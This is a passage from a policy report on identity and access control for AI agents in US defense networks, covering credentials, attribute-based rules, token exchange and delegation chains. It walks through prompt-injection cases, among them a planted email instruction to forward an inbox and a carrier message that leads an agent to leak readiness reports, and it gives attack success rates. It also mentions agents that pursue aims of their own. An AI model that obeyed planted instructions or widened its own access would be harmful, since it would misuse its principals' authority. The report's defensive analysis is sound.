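This classification affects who approves the request. Software can approve low-risk access if the user's record meets conditions the resource's owner set in advance. A high-risk request can go to a supervisor, who confirms the need for access, and to the owner of the system or data. An agent has no supervisor in the ordinary sense. Its sponsor would be the natural substitute, but the sponsor may be the person who wants the agent to have access.

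The guide organizes access around three stages: a *joiner* receives an account and initial permissions, a *mover* changes jobs and has those permissions adjusted, and a *leaver* loses them. It states that this model applies to applications and services as well as people, but its detailed steps are almost entirely about people. To see where those steps would fail for an agent, suppose the logistics command creates its supply agent at 8 a.m., makes 40 copies at 10 a.m., replaces the model at 1 p.m. and retires the agent at 5 p.m.

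The joiner stage starts by checking the user's clearance, citizenship, security training and current job, and the workflow stops the request if a required item is missing. The agent has no citizenship or security training record, so the command would need different checks for it. The command would still have to decide at ten o'clock whether to count each of the 40 copies as a separate joiner. Counting them separately might mean that somebody has to review 40 requests, but if the copies shared one approval, the approver might not know how many there were.

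Reviewing every copy by hand would soon become impractical. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses that found 144 for every human identity. The DoW CIO's guide allows manual checks of requirements such as clearance only as a temporary exception, where automation is not technically feasible. It would be more workable to approve a type of agent once, with a fixed model, fixed permissions and a maximum number of copies, then let software approve each copy that matches.

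The model replacement at one o'clock is the most serious problem. For a person, mover events include a change of job, organization or clearance, and the workflow detects them by monitoring personnel databases. Those databases don't change when an engineer replaces the agent's model, so the permissions approved in the morning would pass to a model that nobody had assessed for them. With the department's current systems, even a human mover event may only produce an alert for someone to review.

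The leaver stage starts with an event such as a resignation or the end of a contract. Neither happens when the agent finishes at five o'clock, so someone has to report that it has retired. Even then, the guide allows 24 hours to disable an account, which is longer than the agent was in use. A credential that expires after an hour would be more effective here than the leaver process.

The guide requires continuous comparison between the permissions the department has approved and those in each system, with orphaned and dormant accounts flagged for correction. This should eventually catch a forgotten agent account. The guide also lets workflows create attributes that the central databases lack, such as sponsorship status or mission assignment, as long as each has an owner, a review schedule and a trigger for revocation. A component could use this provision to record an agent's model version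 and expiry time, and to suspend the agent when its sponsor transfers. The guide does not spell this out for agents, so each component would have to design its own version.

### The dispute over categories

People disagree about whether agents belong in the NPE category or need a new one. The department has so far kept them as NPEs. Its 2020 design, PKI instruction and access instruction all classify software that acts for people this way. The access instruction also requires such software to go through the same authorization methods as human users. This lets the department use its existing certificate authorities, account rules and logs for agents now.

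The written rules fit AI agents a little awkwardly. The PKI instruction bars the use of certificates from the department's non-person entity (NPE) portal as "user certificates", but the access instruction directs NPEs that act as users to get their credentials from that portal. The two rules are compatible if "user certificates" means certificates for people, but then an agent counts as a user when it requests data and as a machine when it requests a certificate.

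Otsuka and colleagues argue for a fresh start. They compare humans and agents in four respects:

- A person has one body, while an agent consists of weights, instructions and credentials that others can change.
- A person persists over time, while an agent's working context often resets.
- A fingerprint is a stable way to verify a person, while an agent has no stable behavior to check against, since the same input can produce different outputs.
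- A person has legal standing, while an agent's authority comes from someone else.

They conclude that designers cannot build agent identity by relaxing or extending systems made for humans, and must start from first principles.

Their points about change and copying are strong. An officer is the same person at login as she was at her background check, but an agent may log in with a different model from the one its sponsor registered. Their point about unpredictable output is weaker, because an identity card doesn't guarantee what its human holder will do either. The department accepts that uncertainty with people partly because it can hold them responsible, but for an NPE it has to hold the sponsor responsible instead.

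The argument is also aimed mainly at identity systems for humans. The NPE category already differs from those because it includes processes that have no body or legal standing, may run for minutes, and depend on a sponsor for accountability. A complete redesign therefore seems unnecessary for issuing credentials, especially since the survey itself rates SPIFFE as ready for use.

A separate type within the NPE category would address much of the problem. The 2020 design has an appendix for NPE type codes, but it contains only the words "Reserved for future version". A code for AI agents could require attributes such as the model version, a hash of the instructions, the creating system and an expiry time. It could also require a new review whenever the model changes. This would not resolve how to establish responsibility when agents pass work to other agents across organizations, which is one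 of the survey's main concerns.

### NIST's work and the intelligence community's plan

Shared standards for agent identity are at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which works with companies to build demonstrations of security technology, has published a concept paper on the subject. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the paper identifies five focus areas but gives no guidance on implementation. A demonstration with working products would be more useful to the department because it could test what happens when an operator copies an agent or replaces its model. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

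A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, combines existing standards into a design that uses credentials carrying two identities and defines explicit stages in an agent's lifecycle. Its security sections were still unfinished when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026.

Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reported on an August speech in which Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said the government had no unified identity system across agencies for non-human users such as autonomous bots. According to the article, the government needs a "digital birth certificate" for people, devices and AI agents, which would be the basis for deciding what each agent may do. Cossa's office has invested in a shared identity management service and planned to start testing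 tools in operational settings that fall.

Like a birth certificate, a record made at an agent's creation could permanently identify its sponsor, the system that launched it and its original model. But the record would need updates to stay accurate if the model is replaced, and it would need a rule for copies of the agent, which have no human equivalent.

A shared service would also have to work under different sets of rules. The department's PKI instruction does not apply to systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a class of closely held intelligence. An agent that gathers material from both defense and intelligence networks could therefore need credentials from separate authorities, and investigators would need a way to connect its two records.

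Cossa hopes that a common identity system will resolve a central conflict in zero trust for agents. The old model gave users as little access as possible, he said, but agencies now give an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently". A common identity would let every agency recognize the agent and trace its actions to a sponsor. It would not narrow the agent's access, so Cossa's plan also includes detailed rules about the data each agent can reach.

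## How policy decides what an agent may reach

A shared identity system could let every agency identify the agent making a request. What the agent can then reach depends on a rule that a person writes and a policy decision point applies. A broad rule lets a mistaken or tricked agent do a lot of damage, while a narrow one sometimes blocks access the agent needs for its work. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure both effects.

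### Attribute-based access control

Under *attribute-based access control*, the decision point works from recorded facts about four things: the subject that makes the request, the resource it wants, the action it wants to take, and the circumstances at the time. This is a function with four inputs and two possible results:

```
decision(s, r, a, c) = allow or deny
```

For the supply agent in the earlier examples, a logistics command might write the following rule. An agent may correct the quantity in a supply record if it runs an approved model version, the record has the label "unclassified logistics", the record belongs to the region the agent serves, and the deadline for the agent's task has not passed. In notation, with M as the command's list of approved model versions:

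```
decision(s, r, a, c) = allow if and only if
    model(s) ∈ M
    and label(r) = "unclassified logistics"
    and region(r) = region(s)
    and a = "correct quantity"
    and time(c) < deadline(c)
```

The policy would block an agent that serves Europe from correcting a record in Korea, because the regions differ. It would also block the agent from deleting a European record. If an engineer replaced the agent's model with a version outside M, every request would fail until someone reviewed the new version. That would close a gap in the department's account workflow, which cannot detect a change of model.

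The older method is role-based access control, in which permissions come with a role. Anyone with the role "supply clerk" might be able to correct any supply record at any hour. Such rules are easier to write and audit, but they can't limit a clerk to one region's records unless the command creates a separate role for each region.

The NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, part of its zero trust manuals, lists both methods among suitable technologies. It recommends that components deny all access by default, to both people and non-person entities (NPEs), and then grant it explicitly. In its Phase One steps, a component writes an access profile for each role, adds conditions such as time or location, and loads the profiles into access control lists. A component could follow these steps and still put all its agents in a single role, with permissions broad enough for the agent that needs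 the most access.

Rules for agents can be much tighter than this. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that checks every action an agent proposes before any tool carries it out. A sample rule lets a banking agent send money only to pay a bill or make a payment, and only if the agent already has permission to read the account balance. The permission to send lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The recipient must also appear in a source that the rule's author trusts, such as the user's instructions.

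### Labels on the data

The supply rule needs a correct label and region on every record. If a record has no label, a decision point that denies by default will refuse the request, and the agent will fail at legitimate work. The owner could quickly fix this by giving the whole database one label, but then the rule could no longer distinguish routine records from sensitive ones.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested software that reads a task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task requires. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all unneeded grants and 34% of the remaining risk, weighted by severity. Noyan argues that a better prediction model would not help much, because this permission covers both harmless and sensitive data. He proposes splitting it by sensitivity, which would require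 the owner to label the data first.

Some labels record how far to trust data rather than who may see it. A supply record might contain a depot code from an official system next to a remarks field that any contractor can fill in. With AgentCap, a policy writer can mark the code as trusted and the remarks as untrusted. The system then refuses to ship goods to an address that appears only in the remarks. In tests, some attacks succeeded because the attacker's value arrived through an unlabeled field.

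Agents also create data. If an agent summarizes ten restricted records in a new file, that file needs a label too, or later access checks will have no record of where its contents came from. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes systems that track restrictions through each step of processing, so that a summary inherits the restrictions on its sources. Zhou and Zhang note that this depends on accurate labels at every boundary the data crosses.

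### Attributes that are true and current

The agent's record must also be correct. If the command moves the agent from Europe to the Pacific but the record still lists Europe, the rule will grant access the agent should no longer have and refuse access it now needs. DISA has admitted that its identity system can't properly evaluate a requester's current attributes at the moment of a request, so these errors could occur even with a well-written rule.

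Who supplies an attribute also matters. In AgentCap, the model declares the purpose of each request, such as paying a bill. An attacker who controls the model's reasoning could have it declare the same purpose for a theft. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore use the declaration to tie the permission to one approved purpose, not as proof, and other checks have to catch the theft. Similarly, a defense component shouldn't let an agent edit its own region or model version attributes.

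An access decision may depend on what has already happened. For example, suppose an agent has permission to order one replacement pump and its request times out. If it tries again, the depot could end up with two pumps, even though the agent's credential was valid both times. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system reserve the pump against the agent's limit before placing the order and use the same identifier for every attempt, so that the supplier can recognize a repeat. This is standard practice in ordinary software, but it is harder with an agent, which may respond to a timeout by trying another supplier or splitting the order in two. The new request will then no longer look like a repeat.

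A correct decision can also lose detail before it reaches the system that enforces it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential grants a general permission to send mail. The mail server finds the credential genuine and would deliver any message to anyone. To avoid this, the controls must allow only effects that the policy permits. A component that checks this would need an accurate description of what each tool can do, and would have to update it whenever the tool changes.

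### Excess access

*Excess access* is the set of permissions an agent has beyond those its task requires. If G is the set of granted permissions and N is the set the task needs, then:

```
excess access = G − N
```

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse in nearly the same way. It counts any action beyond the minimum a user's request requires as privilege escalation, even if the agent's account allows it. The paper concedes that usually nobody knows this minimum in advance.

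A permission also remains a risk for as long as it is valid. Suppose the supply agent has 20 resource-action pairs, where reading stock levels at one depot is one pair and correcting them is another. If all 20 are valid for a 30-day month (720 hours), the agent has 20 × 720 = 14,400 pair-hours of access. If the command instead issues a token for each of the agent's 40 tasks that month, and each token covers five pairs for a quarter of an hour, the total is 40 × 5 × 0.25 = 50 pair-hours, or 1/288 as much. If each token covers exactly what its task needs, the other 14,350 pair-hours were excess.

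The benefit depends on the threat. A thief who steals the agent's credential can use it at any hour, so the full reduction applies. An agent that makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction does so while it is working, which in this example is only 10 hours of the month if no tasks overlap. During those hours, the old arrangement exposes 20 × 10 = 200 pair-hours and the new one exposes 50, only a fourfold reduction, all of it from cutting the number of pairs. Short-lived credentials therefore mainly defend against theft. A component worried about the agent's own behavior should concentrate on limiting what each credential covers.

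The count also treats all pairs as equal. Permission to read a depot's opening hours counts as much as permission to cancel every order in the region. Noyan therefore gives each permission a weight of one, two or three according to its risk, for a total of 31 across all 15 permissions. The weights improve the measure, but they depend on judgment, and an irreversible deletion may be far more than three times as bad as an unneeded look at a file.

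Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can only read personnel files, or only send email outside the department, may be fairly safe, but one that can do both can leak the files. Adding up pair-hours misses this risk. It also ignores speed, since an agent can make hundreds of changes in 15 minutes. A limit on the number of uses, like the single transfer in the banking rule, addresses speed directly.

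Larry Kovalsky, a director at the security vendor Netskope, gives an example of excess access. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer databases. The tokens gave them the same broad access that Drift used for all its work, and they took data from more than 700 organizations. Narrower, shorter-lived tokens would probably have reduced the damage but might not have prevented it, because an attacker who can steal one token may be able to steal the next.

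### Why an agent's needs are hard to know in advance

Because an agent chooses its steps as it works, it may be impossible to list N until the task is over. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice. At first, the agent knows only that it must find the email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to a chat service, so the agent now needs permission to read other messages and to post. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent encounters both the legitimate request and the attack as text partway through the task, so it is hard to write a rule that allows one and blocks the other.

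Even a complete plan doesn't establish which permissions a task needs. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has to write a report. It could process approved records on a local machine, or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Suppose both plans would produce an adequate report. If the agent chooses the outside service, every permission it requests may be essential to that plan, so an administrator who trims unused permissions will find none to remove, even though the local plan would have disclosed less. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for an adequate plan that fits its existing permissions before it asks for more. In their notation, such a plan π satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the agent already has.

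Owners also have a reason to grant agents broad access. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security, in which access to more tools and data lets an agent do more kinds of work but gives attackers more ways to exploit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents are valuable because they can execute tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. It proposes limits at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires a given tool, the details of each call (such as the recipient or the amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to any other agent that helps.

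A component can't leave these limits to the model's own judgment. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four language models with 500 attacks each in two kinds of agent. On average, carefully crafted attacks led the models to misuse their privileges 90.55% of the time in agents that choose each step after seeing the last result, and 79.05% of the time in agents that write a plan first. More capable models tended to do worse because they are better at following complex instructions, including an attacker's.

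### Fixed roles and task permissions

Noyan compared permissions set by role with permissions set by task on 100 test tasks from a fictional company with six departments. The baseline agent held all 15 permissions for every task. Limiting the agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the severity-weighted exposure. Adding the software that predicts each task's needs raised the reduction to 84.4%. Roles alone removed much less because a department's permissions have to cover all its work, and any one task uses only a few of them.

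With both controls in place, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. If that rate held for the supply agent's 40 tasks a month, about nine would fail or have to wait for someone to grant more access. No version met the standard Noyan had set in advance for real use, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that the predictions reach a precision of 0.90.

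The prediction software was a small model that took about 14 minutes to train. On its own, it removed a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, removed a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%. An owner can adjust the balance between these errors, but reducing one increases the other, at least with permissions this coarse.

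The 84.4% figure counts every permission the system removed, including those it should have left, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The figure also assumes that agents start with every permission, which few real organizations allow, and this makes the method look more effective. A fairer comparison is with an agent that already has a department role. The software removed 78.3% of that agent's exposure, which is still a large improvement. The tasks and company policy were synthetic, and a single independent researcher ran the study.

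Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests. These added nothing when the prediction software was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the software, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks used only one permission of the pair, which the agent lost because its role also included the other. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after using the first, but has not tested this.

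### Permissions that change during a task

Progent starts with a narrow set of rules and changes them as the agent learns more. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes an update after each step. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. Changes that only narrow the agent's access take effect at once, but somebody has to approve any that widen it, or the system can refuse them all automatically. In the example of Alice's email, the planted message might fool the language model into proposing permission to forward the inbox, but the logic check would flag this as an expansion.

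Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. Only 6% of rule updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* raises the concern that a malicious tool result may loosen the rules through such updates.

 

The logic check addresses this only if whoever approves expansions can recognize the bad ones. According to the same paper (2026), Progent covers only the agent's use of tools, so it does not protect against an attack meant to make the agent write a false answer.

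AgentCap issues a new permission for each request, under rules people write beforehand. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it on 949 AgentDojo attacks with two models. No attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4, the newer model, but about 5% did with GPT-4o. These succeeded because the attacker only wanted a written answer, the rules did not cover the detail the attacker changed, or the value came through an unlabeled field. An attacker who knew the rules would presumably aim for those gaps. Each test ran only once, so small differences between results may be due to chance.

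Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, report that it kept agents useful, but it did less well in the AgentCap comparison. Agents under attack completed 59.64% of their tasks with Progent and 74.88% with AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao suggest that Progent's automatically written rules often allow only the values that the language model expected, and so block legitimate ones. Their explanation is plausible, although they were testing a competitor to their own system. People had written AgentCap's rules for each set of tasks after reading the task descriptions, an advantage that a component with hundreds of changing tasks would not have.

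*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes the narrowest form of approval. The agent submits a structured description of a proposed action, and a policy gate outside the model approves or refuses it. Each approval works once and only for the exact bytes of the command that will run, so nobody can change the command after approval.

| Method | Source | Effect on exposure or attacks | Cost |
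|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed department role | Noyan | Removes 27.9% of weighted exposure | 2 of 100 tasks lose a needed permission |
| Role plus predicted task needs | Noyan | Removes 84.4% of weighted exposure | 23 of 100 tasks lose a needed permission |
| Rules that change during the task | Shi and colleagues | Attack success falls from 39.9% to 1.0% | 6% of rule updates need approval |
| Permission per request, GPT-4o | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Attack success falls from 45.6% to 5.1% | Task completion without attacks falls 3.1 points |
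| Permission per request, GPT-5.4 | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Attack success falls from 33.2% to 0% | Task completion without attacks falls 7.2 points |
| One-time approval of an exact command | Jing | Attack success falls from 98.3% to 7.7% | The gate wrongly refuses 11.1% of legitimate actions |

The rows can't be ranked because the studies used different tasks, attacks and measures. Across the studies, controls outside the model stopped most of the attacks tested, but they also caused some lost work or required some human approvals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks stopped. Those measurements would also help a defense component, because an agent that keeps failing at its job gives its owner a reason to ask for broader access.

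Ji and colleagues report an even better result for SEAgent, which applies attribute-based rules to agents. It labels each agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves between them, and blocks forbidden paths. No attack succeeded in their tests, and agents completed about as many tasks as without it. But the design assumes that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to, so the tests do not show whether SEAgent would stop an agent that misreads its instructions or pursues an aim of its own.

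None of these tests took place on a military network. Their tasks include bank transfers and office email, and most of the attacks are instructions planted in text. A supply agent on NIPRNet would work with older software and less complete labels, against attackers with time to study its rules, so its results would probably be worse.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The main official advice on the subject is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security center wrote it with the NSA, CISA and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1.

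On access, the agencies ask organizations to:

- limit each agent to the minimum privileges its task requires, for only as long as the task lasts
- replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete
- check identity and permission at a central policy decision point for every request
- require fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action
- keep a registry of agents and deny access to any agent that is not in it
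- stop agents from changing their own privileges
- require a person's approval before any high-impact action

To show why every request needs a check, the guidance describes an organization that gives a customer support agent broad access at startup. The agent's software keeps relying on that original approval, so an attacker who takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent can use its account management functions without another check. The agencies call this a stale "allow" decision. The Defense Department's target level, which requires authentication once per session and then periodically, would allow the same problem.

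Suppose an agent that installs security updates has permission to write anywhere on a company's computers. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. A policy that let the agent only install updates would have blocked the deletion, without anyone needing to judge the insider's motives.

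These requests are consistent with the research. AgentCap provides a decision for each access request, and each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond, so the delay need not be a problem. On a real network, fetching current attributes from other databases would take longer, and frequent checks could cause significant delays because DISA's identity services are slow. The agencies don't say how much lost work an organization should accept, or how to work out the minimum privileges for a task whose steps aren't yet known.

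The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise never granting agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with the department's plans for agents to support battle management up to the execution of strikes. The NSA helped write the guidance and also sets zero trust guidance for classified networks, but this document is general, non-binding advice. A component can follow its technical advice on access and still use agents for work that the agencies advise against.

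The guidance makes recommendations and doesn't require anyone to know what an agent can reach, so Kovalsky overstates it by calling such knowledge "a named federal security requirement". The underlying point is still reasonable, because an owner who can't list an agent's permissions can't remove the excess ones. In a Netskope-sponsored survey of 275 federal civilian and defense technology leaders, only 24% reported high or complete visibility into the software connections through which agents act. Netskope sells products for this problem, so the figure deserves some caution.

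### The dispute over least privilege

Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said in his August speech that AI had "completely spun ZeroTrust on its head", because agents now get everything they need instead of the least access possible.

Other officials and researchers think the old principle still works. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said at an event in October that agents should get minimal privileges instead of inheriting those of the employees who use them, according to MeriTalk (2026). At the same event, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended dividing work among several agents and giving each only the privileges it needs for its part.

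Noyan goes further and argues that least privilege is easier to apply to agents than to people. An officer's tasks reach her through meetings, phone calls and her own initiative, so no access system can track what she is working on at a given moment. An agent's task usually arrives as text that software can read, so permissions can be set for each task. The argument is good, and it explains why rules that people would find unbearable may suit agents, which won't resent having to ask for permission 40 times a month.

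But a task description can be incomplete or false. The access system can predict almost nothing about what the agent will need from a task like "Do what Alice's email asks." Noyan also concedes that an attacker who can alter the task description can make the prediction software grant too much access.

Cossa's phrase "everything it needs" makes him sound further from his critics than he is. Least privilege has always meant giving a user what the task requires, so giving an agent everything it needs departs from that principle only if nobody can say what the agent needs. Cossa proposes a common identity system first, then policy enforcement through "fine-grain attributes" so that data goes only to the functions that require it, which is a form of attribute-based access control. He and his critics disagree mainly about how often an organization can specify an agent's needs before the work starts.

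A command can often write narrow rules for repetitive work. After watching an agent correct supply records for a month, it knows which databases the agent uses and could write rules as narrow as those in AgentCap. The test results support narrow, temporary grants for this kind of work, although such grants would not stop the agent from entering a wrong quantity in a record it is allowed to correct. Cossa's worry is much stronger for open-ended work, such as finding out why shipments to a region keep arriving late. Narrow grants would interrupt the agent repeatedly, and in an emergency its commander might not accept the delay.

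Zhou and Zhang suggest a compromise in which the owner first authorizes limited exploration, then approves anything further separately. The agent investigating late shipments could get an hour of read-only access to one region's shipping records. If it found a wrong depot code, it would request permission to correct that one code, either from a person or under a rule. The exploration stage would still need tight limits on outgoing messages, because an agent that can read a region's records and send email can leak them even if it can't change them.

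## How authority passes from people to agents and between agents

An agent that investigates late shipments usually works for a particular officer and may hand parts of the job to other agents. What it can do depends on how much of the officer's authority it receives, and what the other agents can do depends on how much of that authority it passes on. If a handoff is careless, the next agent receives all of the officer's authority instead of only what its part of the job requires.

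### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can use an officer's authority by *impersonation* or by *delegation*. With impersonation, the agent's credential identifies only the officer, so a database that receives it can't distinguish the agent from the officer. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential identifies both the agent and the officer. These definitions come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard. OAuth is a set of standards that let a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

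The issuer of an impersonation token can still restrict it to certain actions, a short period or a single use. But as with a borrowed login, the log attributes the agent's actions to the officer, which would defeat the purpose of the department's ban on shared identifiers. Delegation also allows finer policies. For example, a supply database could let the officer correct a record herself but reject the same correction from an agent acting for her.

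### A token exchange step by step

In a token exchange, a program trades one token for another that suits the next step of its work. For example, if an officer asks a planning agent to find out why a shipment of pumps is late, the agent can trade its token for one that lets it read the shipping database.

1. The officer logs in, and the agent's software receives a token that represents her. The token may include an entry called *may_act*, which names the agent as a party that can act for her.
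2. The agent sends a request to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It encloses the officer's token (the *subject token*) and its own (the *actor token*), and states which database it wants to use and for what.
3. The server authenticates the agent and checks both tokens. It can use the *may_act* entry to confirm that this agent may act for this officer.
4. The server applies its own policy, then either refuses or issues a new token that names the officer as the subject and the agent as the actor.
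5. The agent presents the new token to the shipping database, which checks it before releasing any records.

In simplified form, the new token would contain:

```
{
  "aud":   "shipping database",
  "sub":   "staff officer",
  "act":   { "sub": "planning agent" },
  "scope": "read",
  "exp":   "10:15"
}
```

The entries list the system that should accept the token, the person whose authority it carries, the agent using that authority, the permitted action and the expiry time. If the agent had left out the actor token in step 2, the server could only have issued an impersonation token. The standard lets operators skip authenticating the agent in step 3, but warns that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for other tokens.

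If the planning agent hands work to a second agent, the second agent can make its own exchange. The server then nests the planning agent's name inside the new actor entry, so the token carries a history of the chain that an investigator can read after an incident. Under the standard, however, earlier actors are "informational only", and a system that receives the token must base its decision on the main entries and the current actor. A database that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request because of what the token records about an earlier agent in the chain.

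The standard doesn't require the new token to carry less authority than the old one. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the new token's scope to reduce abuse, but they leave the policy to each operator. An agent can also request too much authority by accident, because a request covers every listed action at every listed system. For example, an agent that needs to read the shipping database and correct the stock database might list two actions and two systems. It would then request four permissions, including the right to change shipping records.

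Developers have also implemented the standard in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organizations. It is one author's proposal for a standard, and its April version was set to expire on October 29, 2026. Two military services could both support token exchange and still have trouble reading each other's records of who delegated what.

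### The overlap rule

An agent that acts for a person should be able to do only what the person may do, what the agent itself may do, and what the task requires:

```
effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task scope
```

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of sets, so a permission counts only if it appears in all three. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives the general form of this rule, in which an action needs permission from every party that has set a firm limit. Under this rule, a junior officer can't use a powerful agent to read records she isn't cleared for, and an agent that works for a general doesn't gain the general's access.

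When one agent hands work to another, the same calculation starts from what the first agent has:

```
next agent's authority = current agent's authority ∩ next agent's rights ∩ subtask scope
```

Authority can shrink or stay the same along a chain of agents, but it can't grow, because an overlap of permissions can't be larger than any of the sets that go into it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies this rule separately to resources, types of action and data classifications. Prohibitions accumulate, so each agent receives all of its predecessor's prohibitions along with its own. Software outside the agents calculates the result, since an agent that has followed a planted instruction might pass on more authority than it should.

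*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes two further limits. An organization can cap the number of handoffs, or require several parties, such as two out of three, to approve a delegation before it is valid. A commander might want the second limit for any delegation that includes the power to cancel orders.

The overlap rule doesn't require anyone to narrow the authority they pass on. If the planning agent passes all its authority to an agent with an equally broad role, the second agent can reach just as much. Muruaga proves that the agents' reach never increases along a chain, but acknowledges that the proof allows it to stay the same at every handoff.

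### A worked example

In the case of the late pumps, the officer, the planning agent and the task might have these permissions:

```
officer's rights  = { read shipping records, read carrier messages,
                      read stock records, correct stock records,
                      read readiness reports, send outside email }

planner's rights  = { read shipping records, read carrier messages,
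                      read stock records, correct stock records,
                      read readiness reports, read fuel contracts }

task scope        = { read shipping records, read carrier messages,
                      read stock records, correct stock records }
```

The overlap contains the four permissions in the task scope. The planning agent may read fuel contracts for other officers, but it can't during this task because this officer has no right to see them. It also can't send outside email because its own role doesn't include that.

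The planning agent asks a tracing agent to follow the shipment. The tracing agent then gives the carrier's messages to a reader agent to pick out the delivery dates. The table compares a chain that narrows authority at each handoff with one in which every agent receives a copy of a token with all the officer's rights.

| Agent | Reach with narrowing | Reach with inherited rights |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Read shipping records, carrier messages and stock records; correct stock records | All six of the officer's permissions |
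| Tracing agent | Read shipping records and carrier messages | All six |
| Reader agent | Read carrier messages | Read shipping records, carrier messages, stock records and readiness reports; correct stock records; send outside email |

The reader agent has the simplest job but the most contact with text from outside the department. If a carrier's message contains a planted instruction, a reader agent with inherited rights could email readiness reports to a stranger or alter the stock records. Narrowing the agent's rights removes its permission to do either.

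It could still report a false delivery date. The tracing agent would pass the date to the planning agent, which might then wrongly change an accurate stock record that it has permission to edit. Narrowing the authority delegated to each agent does not stop false information from passing back up the chain.

Narrowing also has drawbacks. The planning agent can't hand over a permission it doesn't have, so it must hold every permission its helpers will need, even those it never uses itself. The agent at the top of a long chain will tend to have broad access. If the tracing agent turns out to need another database halfway through, the request may have to go back to the officer.

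### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that an outsider could trick into using its authority on their behalf. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The program was a compiler, which translates the code people write into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics about its use. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output.

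Tymshare's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file, so the company lost its billing information.

Every check in this case worked as designed. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources.

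Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it, so knowing its name would be useless. A narrow token for an AI agent works similarly, tying a particular permission to a particular system and task.

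### Prompt injection and valid credentials

Prompt injection makes an AI agent a confused deputy. A carrier's clerk has no account on the department's network, but an officer's agent that reads the clerk's message does. If the message contains an instruction to attach the latest readiness report to the reply, and the agent follows it, it is using the officer's authority on behalf of the clerk.

Valid credentials don't stop this. The token correctly names the officer and the agent, its scope covers both readiness reports and email, and nothing in the request shows that the idea came from the clerk. Stronger authentication would only confirm with more certainty that the request came from the right agent.

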